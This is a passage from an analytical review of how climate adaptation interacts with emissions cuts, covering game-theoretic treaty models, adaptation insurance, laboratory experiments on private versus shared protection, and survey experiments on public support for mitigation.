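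Countries may also cut emissions when others do for reasons unrelated to adaptation. Finus and colleagues found no estimates of the slope of countries' reaction functions for climate policy, but they cite statistical studies in which environmental standards rise together across countries or regions. These studies mostly attribute this to trade, the spread of cleaner technology and political pressure from neighbours. If one country's wind farms make turbines cheaper everywhere, others may build more of them regardless of how much they have adapted to climate change.

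## Treaty models in which adaptation is negotiated too

When countries act alone, building adaptation before setting emissions leaves all of them worse off, because each overbuilds to shift emissions cuts onto the others. The same order can help a treaty. If members agree on their adaptation before anyone sets emissions, a country that leaves changes what everyone builds and therefore what everyone emits. It may then lose more by leaving than it would by leaving a treaty that covers only emissions.

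In these models, countries first decide whether to join a treaty, then invest in adaptation that they cannot undo, and finally choose their emissions. Members of an emissions-only treaty choose adaptation individually and emissions jointly, while members of an adaptation-only treaty do the reverse. Members of a complete treaty choose both jointly. Countries outside the treaty always choose both individually.

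A treaty that covers only adaptation can lower emissions, even though a sea wall removes no carbon dioxide. A country behind a high wall emits more, which harms the others. Countries that plan their walls together take this harm into account and build less. Because they are then less protected, each cuts emissions more out of self-interest. The table shows this effect in the running two-country example, with figures that follow from the example's payoff function.

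| Treaty between A and B, with adaptation built first | Adaptation per country | Total emissions | Payoff per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0.72 | 1.36 | 0.434 |
| Adaptation-only | 0.545 | 1.273 | 0.455 |
| Emissions-only or complete | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Complete, but the emissions part fails after both have built | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.453 |

The adaptation-only treaty brings nearly a third of the gain from full cooperation, although neither country promises to cut anything.

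### Treaties that can include every country

Breton and Sbragia (2019), in *The Impact of Adaptation on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many identical countries would join each type of treaty. Their damage function has the same form as the running example's, so there is leakage. They found that an emissions-only treaty has at most two members. The other two types can include from a few countries to all of them, and they have more members when damage is larger relative to the cost of cutting emissions.

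The table shows their results for a hundred countries when the cost coefficient for damage is about 312 times the one for adaptation. The savings are reductions in the world's total costs relative to having no treaty.

| Damage coefficient divided by the coefficient for cuts | Members, adaptation-only | Members, complete | Saving, adaptation-only | Saving, complete | Saving under full cooperation |
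|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11 | 2 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 43% |
| 0.39 | 76 | 66 | 27% | 39% | 91% |
| 6.25 | 98 | 98 | 98.3% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.95% |

This is the opposite of the paradox of cooperation, since the largest treaties form where there is most to gain.

The last row shows most clearly why a complete treaty can hold. When every country belongs, there is no outsider to leave the cuts to, so no country over-builds. If one country leaves, it and the members each gain a reason to build high walls and leave more of the cutting to the other side. By the paper's formulas, total emissions then rise from 0.03 to 3.1, and the cost to the country that left triples. If countries chose adaptation and emissions at the same time, one country's departure would barely change total emissions, and that country would escape almost all of its costs.

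Adaptation-only treaties benefit because the members' restraint spreads to outsiders. When members build lower walls, world emissions fall, so outsiders build lower walls too. If members cut emissions instead, outsiders would partly offset the cut by emitting more. When one of the 76 members in the second row leaves, its own emissions rise by 0.2, but world emissions rise by more than 0.7.

Breton and Sbragia (2019) work through this second case in detail. Without climate policy, each of the hundred countries would emit 1 unit.

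| Treaty among 100 countries | Members | Total emissions | Average cost per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – | 91.7 | 26.2 |
| Adaptation-only | 76 | 77.9 | 19.2 |
| Complete | 66 | 70.7 | 15.9 |
| Complete, but the emissions part fails after countries have built | 66 at first | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Complete, with adaptation and emissions chosen at once | 2 | 88.7 | 24.6 |
| Full cooperation | 100 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

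The complete treaty has fewer members than the adaptation-only one but achieves more. It still falls far short of full cooperation, partly because its 66 members adapt so much that they have little reason to make deep emissions cuts. Each cuts its emissions by 41%. If the same 66 countries chose adaptation and emissions together, they would eliminate their emissions, and each would bear a cost of only 5.8. But a country could then lower its cost to 3.5 by leaving, so that treaty would collapse. The smaller cuts keep the cost of membership low enough for countries to stay.

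### How cheap adaptation has to be

In every case that the 2019 paper tabulates, the damage coefficient is at least 156 times the adaptation coefficient. With these coefficients, a country acting alone builds enough adaptation to offset more than 99% of the world's emissions. In the worked example without a treaty, 99.8% of each country's climate costs are spending on adaptation rather than damage. The treaty saves so much because it relieves countries of this enormous adaptation spending.

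The same formulas give only small treaties in a more ordinary case. With ten countries, equal coefficients for damage and adaptation, and a coefficient for cuts twenty times as large, they give at most three members for an adaptation-only treaty and two for a complete one. The three-member treaty lowers the world's costs by less than half a percent.

The assumptions here are not much milder than Borrero and Rubio's requirement for a full treaty, which looked unrealistic. These assumptions also apply to all climate harm, including damage to ecosystems and losses that no wall can prevent. The model shows that large treaties with large gains are possible in principle even when countries offset one another's cuts, but it gives little reason to expect such treaties at realistic costs of adaptation.

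Some earlier models also produced large adaptation treaties, but they assumed that one country's adaptation benefits others, for example through shared knowledge. Breton and Sbragia (2019) credit Masoudi and Zaccour (2017) with this result and show that large adaptation treaties can form without such spillovers. Borrero and Rubio, using linear damage, found that adaptation-only treaties had six members unless adaptation was almost perfectly effective.

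### When adaptation removes a share of the damage

A dike that offsets a fixed rise in the sea fits the 2019 model well. A flood-warning system or a cooler hospital is more likely to prevent a certain share of the harm. Rohrer and Rubio (2023), in *The Strategic Role of Adaptation in International Environmental Agreements*, studied this second kind of protection. According to Breton and Sbragia's survey, the payoff in their numerical work is

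e_i(2 − e_i) − γ(1 − βa_i/(a_i + 1))E² − δa_i.

Here γ scales the damage and δ scales the cost of adaptation, while β is the largest share of damage that adaptation can prevent. If β is 0.6, adaptation can prevent at most 60% of the damage, however much a country spends. Countries still partly offset one another's emissions cuts, as in the 2019 model.

| Treaty type, with adaptation built first | Damage depends on E − a | Adaptation removes a share of damage |
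|---|---|---|
| Emissions-only | At most 2 members | 2 members |
| Adaptation-only | From a few members to all | At most 3 members |
| Complete | From 2 members to all | All countries |

The two models differ most on adaptation-only treaties, so the kind of protection matters a great deal for such treaties. In both, a complete treaty can include every country, and Rohrer and Rubio report that this holds even when the treaty brings large gains.

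The survey's further claim that full membership is the only stable outcome, whatever the parameter values, cannot be right for every value of β. If adaptation removes almost none of the damage, the game is nearly the same as the one without adaptation, in which at most two countries sign. The payoff function above also gives counterexamples when adaptation is quite effective. With ten countries, β = 0.9 and both γ and δ equal to 0.01, a member of the full treaty gets 0.755 but could get 0.775 by leaving. The result probably depends on conditions that the survey leaves out, and until someone states them, it is weak evidence that complete treaties would attract every country.

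### Which countries adapt more

It matters politically whether a treaty has its members protect themselves more or less than outsiders do, but the literature is unclear on this. The survey describes Rohrer and Rubio's results inconsistently. In one passage, members of a complete treaty adapt less than outsiders, and in another they always adapt more. Its two statements about large emissions-only treaties also contradict each other.

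The payoff function implies that members of a complete treaty adapt more than outsiders, or equally if there is only one outsider, and that members of an adaptation-only treaty adapt less. It also implies that members of an emissions-only treaty adapt more than outsiders if they number fewer than (N − 1)/2, and less if they make up at least half of the N countries.

The 2019 paper gives the same answers for complete and adaptation-only treaties, but in its results members of emissions-only treaties always adapt more, which comes from an error. The paper shows that all members of such a treaty make equal cuts, however much each has adapted. Yet its formulas imply that when one member adapts more, that member cuts less and the others cut more. If all members' cuts fall equally, as they should, the 2019 model gives the same (N − 1)/2 rule. The two damage functions therefore agree on who adapts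 more under all three treaties.

The error also affects the size of emissions-only treaties. The paper's proof that at most two countries sign holds every country's adaptation fixed, so it covers treaties signed after countries have adapted. If countries sign first, one leaving the treaty changes adaptation as well as emissions. In the worked example with a hundred countries, the corrected formulas give a stable treaty of four, whereas the paper reports no stable treaty. Those four would lower world emissions by less than half a percent, so the paper's conclusion that an emissions-only treaty achieves very little still holds.

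### Reopening the treaty after the walls are built

Under a complete treaty, countries build their adaptation defences first and cut emissions later. Once the defences are built, a member's departure can no longer trigger over-building, so the treaty loses the threat that kept members from leaving.

Breton and Sbragia (2019) test this objection by letting members reconsider after they have built their adaptation measures. Once adaptation is fixed, at most two countries want to keep coordinating their emissions, so any larger treaty breaks up and is not what game theorists call renegotiation-proof. The survey notes that Rohrer and Rubio do not address this problem, although it also applies to their treaty, whose members build adaptation measures before they cut emissions.

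In the worked example, little is lost when the 66 members stop coordinating their cuts. Total emissions rise from 70.7 to 71.4, and the average cost from 15.9 to 16.3. Because the members built lower walls than they would have without a treaty, they still have more reason to cut emissions. Costs remain 38% below the level without a treaty, compared with 39% if the treaty had held.

This outcome occurs only if countries build their walls expecting the emissions part of the treaty to last, and it unexpectedly ends. Governments that foresaw this would plan their walls differently. The 2019 paper argues that if all coordination of emissions is going to end, the complete treaty amounts to an adaptation-only treaty from the start. In the example, an adaptation-only treaty lowers costs by 27%.

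Adaptation-only treaties have no promised cuts to abandon, but they work by keeping walls lower than each member would like, and members can raise them later. In the two-country example, each country builds 0.545 under the treaty, but once emissions have reached 1.273, its best level of protection is 0.636. Each would therefore want to raise its wall, and if both expect this beforehand, the restraint achieves nothing. The models rule out later additions by letting countries build only once.

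Members of a complete treaty have no such temptation while the treaty holds, because they have built at least as much protection as their emissions justify, but they are tempted to drop the cuts. Neither type of treaty fully enforces itself, so both would need monitoring and some penalty for breaking them.

### Unequal regions and voluntary pledges

The results so far concern identical countries, but De Bruin, Weikard and Dellink (2011) used an applied model with twelve unequal regions and checked all 4,084 possible coalitions for stability. They varied how much regions adapt in advance to see how this changes the temptation to free-ride and whether regions can gain by adapting too much. Breton and Sbragia (2024), in *International environmental agreements in the presence of adaptation and self-image*, place this work among the models with prior adaptation. They describe the common finding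 of these models as larger participation when the treaty regulates adaptation.

Their own 2024 model does not share that finding. They drop the assumption that members act as one player, because countries under the Paris Agreement of 2015 set their own policies. Members instead endorse a common emissions target, T, and each then chooses its adaptation and emissions for itself. A member that emits x gets an extra payoff of

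δ(E/N)(T − x),

where E/N is average emissions. In this formula δ measures how much the country cares about its pledge. The term is positive if the country does better than the target, which stands for pride, and negative if it misses it, which stands for the shame of public criticism. Either counts for more when world emissions are high.

In simulations of this model, letting countries adapt never raised participation and sometimes lowered it. Emissions rose, though countries were better off overall. When members also coordinated their adaptation, participation hardly changed, but members adapted less. Total emissions fell and total welfare rose, especially when many countries had joined. More ambitious targets drove members away and raised world emissions.

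Coordinated adaptation can therefore be worthwhile even if it attracts no new members. But in this model a country that leaves gives up only the pride and shame attached to its pledge, and the other members do not respond as a group. The larger treaties in the 2019 paper depend on such a group response, which has no obvious counterpart in the Paris Agreement.

### Insurance that rewards emissions cuts

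Countries could also reward mitigation by lowering the cost of adaptation. Doncaster, Tavoni and Dyke (2017), in *Using adaptation insurance to incentivize climate-change mitigation*, propose that countries or individuals buy insurance to cover adaptation to natural hazards that climate change makes worse. Buyers would pay now for future climate costs, and their premiums would fall as they progressed towards a mitigation target.

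In their analysis, the scheme can sustain cooperation if the premium without mitigation is at least four times the mitigation target per player. For example, if each country's target costs it 10 million dollars, the premium without mitigation must be at least 40 million. They find that the condition still holds when players differ in wealth, vulnerability and ability to pay.

A discount gives a country much more reason to cut emissions if it depends on that country's own cuts rather than on everyone's. Suppose ten countries each face that 40 million premium and the discount depends on their combined progress. A country that spends 10 million to meet its own target lowers its premium by only 4 million, so on cost alone it would rather let the others pay. If the discount depended on its own cuts, it would save the full 40 million. The incentive would then work like a tax on emissions, and no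 country could get a discount from another's cuts.

Either way, countries must be unable to avoid the premium. A government could decline the insurance and build its own defences, as a self-interested country would in the treaty models. Lenders or an international fund might be able to make the insurance a condition of funding, but this would bind poor countries more than rich ones. Doncaster and colleagues describe the approach as untried.

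### What existing agreements coordinate

No climate treaty sets how much its members must adapt. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 commits its parties to cooperate in preparing for adaptation and to draw up plans for coasts, water and farming. The Paris Agreement sets a global goal of stronger adaptation and calls for countries to plan for it, but does not set a level for each country. Other arrangements, such as the Green Climate Fund, pay for adaptation. The 2019 paper describes adaptation-only treaties as hypothetical.

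It nevertheless presents its results as support for the growing attention to adaptation in climate talks. This goes too far, because negotiators want countries to adapt more, while a treaty helps in the models by getting countries to adapt less than they would without it. Under the 76-member treaty in the worked example, members spend much less on protection and suffer about ten times as much climate damage as they would with no treaty. Their total costs still fall by more than a quarter, but a government would struggle to justify the weaker protection to people whose town had flooded.

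Limits on protection would also make little sense for poor countries, which often have too little of it and whose emissions are small. Such limits would be useful, if at all, among a few large emitters that can afford to over-build, but those governments have shown no sign of wanting to negotiate limits on sea walls.

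## Laboratory experiments with private protection and shared cuts

In the models, countries pursue their own interest and correctly foresee what others will do, but people playing for real money often do neither. In the experiments below, participants could spend money on protecting themselves or their whole group. Most were students in groups of four, so they are a poor stand-in for governments. But an experimenter can change one feature of a game at a time, which nobody can do with climate policy.

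### A game played in 34 countries

Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, with 7,504 students, and reported it in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*. Each group had two rich players, who started with 120 units of money, and two poor players, who started with 80. In each of ten rounds, a player could spend up to 20 units on private protection, shared protection or both. Private protection cost 60 units and covered only the buyer, while shared protection cost the group 160 and covered all four players, including any who had paid nothing. At the end, players kept their unspent money if they had either kind of protection and lost it otherwise.

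Each group of four players started with 400 units. Buying only shared protection cost the group 160 units, or 40 per player if split equally, and left it with 240. If all four players bought private protection instead, they spent 60 each, or 240 in total, and the group had 160 left.

On average, groups ended with 86 units, little more than half of what they would have had if everyone had ignored the shared option. Only 15 of the 1,876 groups kept the full 240 units. Although 61% of groups reached the shared target, in four-fifths of these at least one player had also bought private protection. The published totals imply that about two-fifths of all private buyers were in groups that reached the target, so each paid 60 units for protection they did not need.

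Rich players bought private protection almost twice as often as poor players (62% against 32%), and more often in every country. Before the game, participants said a fair contribution to shared protection was about 43% of a rich player's money and 40% of a poor player's. Contributions at those rates would have totalled 167 units, just enough to reach the target. Poor players did give 40%, but rich players gave only 31%, and the average group collected 139 units.

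This is a greater risk for poor players than for rich ones. If both rich players stop contributing, the two poor players can reach the target only by spending everything they have. Private protection would leave a poor player with 20 units and a rich player with 60. In the end, 16% of poor players and 6% of rich players had no protection.

Malthouse and colleagues report that inequality rose in every country, and that the average Gini coefficient within groups went from 0.10 to 0.71. The coefficient is zero when everyone has the same amount, and in a group of four the ordinary version reaches its maximum of 0.75 when one player has everything. An average of 0.71 is hard to reconcile with almost nine in ten players ending up protected, so it is more believable that inequality rose than that it rose by this much.

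It made no difference how the rich players had become rich. In some groups the richer places went to those who scored best on a five-minute adding task, in others a lottery assigned them, and in the rest players did not know which method had been used. About 47% of players bought private protection in each case. Malthouse and colleagues think that players stopped attending to fairness once they had other players' decisions to respond to. The game did not test whether people behave differently when they have caused the danger themselves, which is a more important question for climate policy.

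Two kinds of behaviour were associated with success in almost every country. Each extra unit that a group contributed in the first round raised its odds of reaching the shared target by 11%, so ten extra units nearly tripled them. This is partly because early contributions count towards the target. Each additional conditional cooperator, a player who contributes more after others have contributed more, raised the odds by 56%. This association was positive in every country except Senegal.

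Malthouse and colleagues suggest that climate clubs or matching arrangements could encourage both kinds of behaviour. But they had not planned these analyses in advance, and the groups with many early contributors may have differed in other ways. The same caution applies to their finding that private protection was less common in countries whose cultures emphasise harmony and more common in those whose cultures emphasise hierarchy.

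They call the overall pattern the "private solution trap", in which private solutions weaken support for a cheaper shared one and leave people who cannot easily afford their own exposed. Their data are stronger on who ends up exposed than on whether private protection weakens support. Every group had the private option, so we can't tell how many would have reached the target without it. Groups with several private buyers kept less money, but players could see the shared total after each round, and some may have bought private protection because the shared fund was already falling behind. Earlier, much smaller experiments give better evidence on cause and effect.

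### What happens as private protection gets cheaper

Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, used a similar game with 160 participants in 40 groups at Leiden University. Each player received 10 units per round for ten rounds. Shared protection always cost 160, or 40 per player, while the price of private protection varied between 40 and 80.

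When private protection cost 80 units, 80% of players solved the problem together, but when it cost 40, 99% protected themselves. On average, groups moved to the shared solution only when private protection cost more than 1.7 times a player's share of the shared solution, or about 68 units. This threshold is unlikely to hold in general, since most groups in the 34-country game reached the shared target at a ratio of 1.5.

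The models predict that cheaper adaptation leads to smaller emissions cuts, and the game's results match that prediction. But less cooperation did not always mean more waste. At a price of 40, four private solutions cost the same as one shared solution, so players who gave up on sharing lost nothing. Groups wasted most at intermediate prices, when some members paid for shared protection and others for their own. Across all prices, a group could have saved 45 units on average by coordinating on the shared solution.

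Buying private protection differs from free-riding because a player who has it gains nothing more from others' contributions. Gross and De Dreu also measured generosity by asking participants to divide money between themselves and a stranger. More generous people gave slightly more to the shared fund (correlation 0.17) but spent no less on private protection (correlation 0.00). Some people may buy protection because they prefer to rely on themselves, and others because they fear that the group will fail. The experiment could not separate these motives.

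In a second version, players could punish each other after every round by paying 1 unit to take 3 from another player. Groups reached the shared solution more often but ended up poorer. Contributors mainly punished players who were protecting themselves, and those players punished the most generous contributors in return. Free-riding did not fall. Trade sanctions can hold a climate treaty together in theory, but this result suggests that retaliation could cancel part of the gain.

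### Unequal access to private protection

Unlike the other two experiments, the one in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) included rounds in which nobody could buy private protection. Its 200 participants played in 50 groups of four. Every round was a complete game, with 360 new units for each group. In half the groups, every player received 90 units. In the other half, two players received 120 and two received 60. Shared protection cost 180 units, and private protection, when available, cost 75, 65, 55 or 45.

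| Private protection | Groups reaching the shared target | Players protecting themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | 78% | – |
| Costs 45, equal groups | 0% | 93% |
| Costs 45, unequal groups | 26% | 55% |

The same groups played with and without the private option, in varying order, so the fall from 78% is good evidence that the option itself reduced cooperation. The fall mattered little for the equal groups, because 45 units is also a player's equal share of the shared cost and only 7% were left without protection. In the unequal groups, at least 19% had no protection.

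At prices of 75 and 65, the poorer players could not afford private protection. Richer players sometimes withdrew their support when the poorer ones gave less, and the poorer ones then gave more. This resembles the bargaining advantage of a well-protected country, although the players could not make offers or side payments.

Generosity mattered more here than in the 2019 experiment. Richer players who valued other people's welfare less gave less to the shared fund, and the poorer members of their groups did worse.

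Groups could also vote to let an outsider with no stake in the result decide how everyone's money was spent. Poorer players supported this in 51% of votes and richer players in 37%, and a majority agreed only 30% of the time. The outsiders chose the shared solution more often and would have narrowed the gap between rich and poor.

### Votes to abolish private protection

A group could also deal with the problem by removing the private option. Gross and Böhm (2020), in *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality*, ran two studies in which groups could vote to remove it. The groups voted overwhelmingly to do so, after which cooperation rose and inequality fell. But support was weaker when private protection was cheaper.

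Gross and Böhm link the weaker support to the individualism of wealthier societies. Self-interest could also explain it. In the equal groups of the previous experiment, a player who paid an equal share of the shared cost kept 45 units. A player who bought private protection kept 15 units if it cost 75, and 45 if it cost 45. Giving up the private option could therefore gain a player 30 units at the higher price but nothing at the lower one.

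These votes are the closest laboratory equivalent of an adaptation-only treaty, since both limit private protection. Software enforces the limit in the laboratory, but under a treaty countries would have to check one another's sea walls. A ban also makes failure worse. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, 22% of the groups without private protection still missed the shared target, and all four players in those groups then lost everything they had kept.

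### Games modelled on climate policy

In the games described so far, protection is all or nothing. In two other experiments, the loss is more or less likely rather than certain, and private protection removes only part of it.

In *Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Hasson, Löfgren and Visser (2009) asked students at the University of Cape Town to imagine they were policymakers. Each had 100 units and made a single choice between mitigation and adaptation. If all four members of a group adapted, a disaster was certain, and each member who mitigated reduced its probability by 17.5 percentage points. Adaptation roughly halved a player's own loss. In the low-vulnerability version, a player who had mitigated lost 80 units in a disaster, and one who had adapted lost 42. In the high-vulnerability version, the losses were about 50% larger.

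| Average payoff of a player | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| All four adapt | 58 | 37 |
| All four mitigate | 76 | 64 |
| The player adapts, the other three mitigate | 80 | 70 |

When vulnerability was low, 28% of players mitigated, compared with 25% when it was high, which is not a significant difference. The paper reports a sample of 144 students, but its results tables cover only 64, so the comparison is between nine people out of 32 and eight out of 32. A sample this small could easily miss a true difference of 20 percentage points.

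The result would be weak evidence about adaptation even with a larger sample. Higher vulnerability raised the value of mitigation and adaptation in the same proportion, so it left the balance between them unchanged.

Hasson and colleagues then asked the players what they would do if they knew the others' choices. With low vulnerability, 47% said they would mitigate even if nobody else did, although only 28% had mitigated when money was at stake. The share willing to mitigate rose to about 60% in both versions if all three others did. The players earned nothing for these answers, which probably exaggerate how cooperative people would be.

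McEvoy, Haller and Blanco (2022), in *The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation and Adaptation*, came closer to the climate models. Their 192 students at the University of Innsbruck played ten periods in 48 fixed groups of four. The instructions spoke of group insurance and private insurance instead of climate policy. A player's expected payoff in each period was

10 − m − a − (1 − 0.025M)(20 − 1.5a),

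where m is the player's spending on mitigation, a is the player's spending on adaptation and M is the group's total mitigation. Each token of mitigation made the loss 2.5 percentage points less likely for everyone. Each token of adaptation reduced the player's own loss by 1.5 tokens if it happened.

A token of mitigation saves the whole group up to 2 tokens but saves the player who pays for it at most 0.5, so a purely self-interested player never mitigates. If everyone spends everything on adaptation, each ends up with −5, compared with −10 if nobody mitigates and adaptation is impossible. If everyone spends everything on mitigation, each gets 0. (Players also had savings to cover their losses.)

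Players in half of the groups could adapt as well as mitigate. In the first period, they spent 5.44 tokens on mitigation, significantly less (19%) than the 6.69 tokens spent by players who could only mitigate. They also spent 2.77 tokens on adaptation. More than half of that was money that players without the option kept, so mitigation fell by less than the amount spent on adaptation.

The paper's figures imply averages of about 5.7 and 4.5 tokens over all ten periods, which is much the same gap. But McEvoy and colleagues report that the average treatment effects disappear once the analysis covers every period and accounts for repeated decisions by the same people. With only 12 groups in each version of the game, a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

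The experiment's main purpose was to test non-binding pledges. In half of the groups, players announced how much they would spend on mitigation before they spent anything. When players could adapt, pledges raised first-period mitigation from 5.44 to 7.31 tokens. When they could not adapt, the increase from 6.69 to 7.42 tokens was not significant.

The payoffs may explain why pledges might help more when people can adapt. If the group spends more than about 13 tokens on mitigation, another token of adaptation saves less than it costs. A player who believes the others' pledges therefore has less reason to adapt, and adapting less leaves that player with more to gain from mitigation.

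The effect faded as the game went on, with players pledging less and falling further short of their pledges. They also trusted pledges less when adaptation was possible, expecting the other three players to fall short by 2.9 tokens in total, compared with 1.1 when it was not. In another experiment, reported in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) combined pledges with financial penalties and peer evaluation and found that the agreements did not reduce emissions.

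McEvoy and colleagues also describe a related game by Blanco and colleagues (2020), in which members of the same group had different amounts to lose. Those with less at risk contributed less to shared protection. Players also bought more private protection when they expected others to contribute less. These results support the idea that a well-protected country makes smaller cuts, and the game tests it more directly than comparisons between groups whose members are all equally vulnerable.

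### How closely the games resemble the models

| Experiment | Private protection | Comparison without private protection | Order of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and De Dreu | Complete | No | Players spend on both over ten rounds |
| Gross and colleagues | Complete | Yes | Both at once, then a new game |
| Malthouse and colleagues | Complete | No | Players spend on both over ten rounds |
| Hasson and colleagues | Removes about half the loss | No | A single choice of one or the other |
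| McEvoy and colleagues | Removes up to three-quarters of the loss | Yes | Both at once, then a new period |

The evidence that private protection reduces cooperation therefore rests mainly on two experiments with 98 groups between them. The reduction was large in one and modest in the other. Their measures differ, so the effects cannot be compared exactly, but the models predict a difference in this direction, because complete protection leaves a player with no further interest in what the group does. In the running two-country example, however, a country that has adapted still suffers half the harm it otherwise would from an extra tonne of emissions, so games with complete protection probably exaggerate how far sea walls and irrigation would reduce emissions cuts.

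The fixed target also changes the problem. If the four players in the 34-country game each pay 40 towards shared protection, nobody gains by paying less, because the group would miss the target. If one player pulls out, the other three can still meet the target by paying about 53 each, which is cheaper than private protection. If two pull out, the other two would have to pay 80 each and would do better to protect themselves.

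If players expect the others to buy private protection, their best choice is to buy it too. So the group can settle on either the private or the shared solution, and the difficulty is trusting that enough people will choose the shared one. In most of the climate models, by contrast, a country gains by cutting less even when it fully trusts the others to keep to the treaty. The target games are closer to *Dikes versus windmills*, where a treaty collapses if one member leaves.

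Early contributions may work well in the game because they can reassure people who fear that a shared project will fail. They would do less to persuade a government that expects a treaty to succeed and would prefer other countries to pay for it.

### Predictions that still need a test

None of these experiments tests whether building protection early shifts the burden of cuts to others. In the 34-country game, a player could finish buying private protection within three rounds, but the others saw only the shared total, so the purchase could not influence them. Gross and De Dreu showed players what everyone had spent, but let players choose when to buy protection and did not compare early with late purchases. A proper test would make some groups buy visible, irreversible protection before anyone contributed, while other groups made both choices at once. It would also need a game in which every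 contribution helps a little, because with a fixed target people may give up if a partner withdraws.

The games provide equally little evidence about leakage and matching as the models define them. Conditional cooperators match other people's contributions, but they may do so out of fairness or because the target now looks within reach. McEvoy and colleagues' game cannot show matching that comes from reduced protection, because under its payoffs a self-interested player has no reason to mitigate, whatever the others do. Experimenters could give some groups a damage function with a positive curvature parameter and others one with a negative parameter, then see whether players' responses to others' mitigation change direction.

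Players in the five games in the table also never decide whether to join a treaty, so these experiments provide no evidence on whether adaptation makes stable coalitions larger, or whether complete treaties attract more members than emissions-only ones. Nor can players pay for one another's protection in exchange for larger contributions, so bargains over adaptation aid remain untested.

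## Opinion surveys and the record of national climate policy

Outside the laboratory, adaptation could weaken mitigation by making voters or governments lose interest in cutting emissions. Researchers have studied voters much more than governments, mostly with survey experiments. They give randomly chosen participants information about adaptation, then ask all participants about mitigation.

Information about adaptation could either weaken or strengthen people's desire to prevent climate change. People who feel better protected may accept more danger, which psychologists call risk compensation. But hearing about flood walls may also remind people that floods are coming and make them more eager to prevent climate change, which is known as risk salience.

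### What people say after hearing about adaptation

*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) reports two early experiments. In the first, people read one of three versions of an article about a new irrigation technology, which described it as a way to save resources, cut emissions or withstand drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than those who read the other two, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. The second experiment did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment gave any sign that news about adaptation lowers support for mitigation. However, the subsidy was for a technology that also protects farmers, so support for it is an imperfect measure of support for mitigation.

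*Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other* (Urban, Vačkářová and Badura, 2021) reports five experiments in four countries with 4,800 participants. The researchers used Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data support the absence of an effect. They found no evidence that attention to adaptation weakens mitigation, and some weak evidence that it strengthens it. According to *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025), only two of the five experiments showed this strengthening effect.

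These results make a large fall in support unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter. The experiments averaged 960 participants each. If half of them heard about adaptation, an experiment that found no difference would still be compatible with a fall as large as about 0.13 standard deviations. When opinion is evenly split, a fall of that size turns about five people in a hundred from supporters into opponents, which could decide a close vote. Pooling all five experiments would reduce that figure to about two in a hundred.

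Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, told Americans what adaptation would cost and found slightly more support for a petrol tax. The model of Ingham and colleagues predicts this result if the information made adaptation seem more expensive than people had assumed, so the finding need not be evidence against a trade-off between adaptation and mitigation.

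Jia, Tian and Liu (2021), in *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, claim to find risk compensation in three experiments with 1,500 Chinese students. In the first, students thought climate change less risky after reading about new green technologies. But their risk scores fell by 2.42 points when the article did not mention climate change and by 2.23 when it presented the technologies as adaptation. The difference is not significant, and risk compensation would have made the second fall larger than the first.

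The published averages also raise doubts, because in all six groups the score for environmental behaviour in the third experiment is exactly 5.5 points higher than the score for feeling reassured in the first. Separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amount in every group, so the results deserve little weight unless someone can explain the constant gap.

### An experiment with Norwegian farmers

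Byfuglien and colleagues surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers and included 369 of them in the main analysis. The experiment used videos about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop. One group watched a 90-second video about how these crops protect a farm from climate damage, another watched one about how they help limit climate change, and a third watched nothing. The growers then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions.

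| Video | Average support before | Average support after | In favour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4.47 | 54% |
| Mitigation | 4.6 | 4.80 | 66% |
| Adaptation | 4.8 | 4.92 | 75% |

Growers who saw the adaptation video were 0.44 points more supportive than those who saw no video, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.79. They also became more concerned about local climate damage, which is consistent with the risk-salience explanation.

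However, the two groups already differed by about 0.3 points before anyone watched a video, and the main analysis does not adjust for this. Support rose by only about 0.1 points after the adaptation video and 0.2 after the mitigation video. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large fall in support but weak evidence of a rise.

Neither video changed what the growers did. Almost half said they intended to apply for a cover-crop subsidy, but only 15% to 17% of each group applied that year. A change would have been hard to interpret anyway, because cover crops both store carbon and protect the farm.

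Survey results are another reason not to expect much from risk salience. The economist Stantcheva and her co-authors surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that videos explaining how climate policies work increased support for them, but videos that only showed the effects of climate change did not.

### Dividing a fixed sum

People in these experiments could support both mitigation and adaptation, but a government with a limited budget has to choose. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) asked 2,182 Germans to divide 10 euros each between mitigation projects around the world and adaptation projects in Germany. The researchers actually donated the money for a tenth of the participants. Before deciding, most participants read a text about extreme weather that predicted either mild or drastic changes.

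| Text about extreme weather | Average amount given to mitigation |
|---|---|
| Germany this decade, mild | €5.77 |
| Germany this decade, drastic | €5.33 |
| The world until 2100, mild | €5.51 |
| The world until 2100, drastic | €5.87 |
| No text | €5.30 |

Reading the drastic text about Germany rather than the mild one shifted about 43 cents from mitigation to adaptation, while reading the drastic text about the world shifted 36 cents the other way. Heckenhahn and colleagues warn that campaigns about damage close to home may lead people to favour adaptation over mitigation.

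But people who read the drastic text about Germany gave mitigation about the same as people who read no text at all. The difference may therefore come from the mild text as much as from the drastic one. (The group without a text was small and differed from the others in age and gender, so it is not an ideal comparison.)

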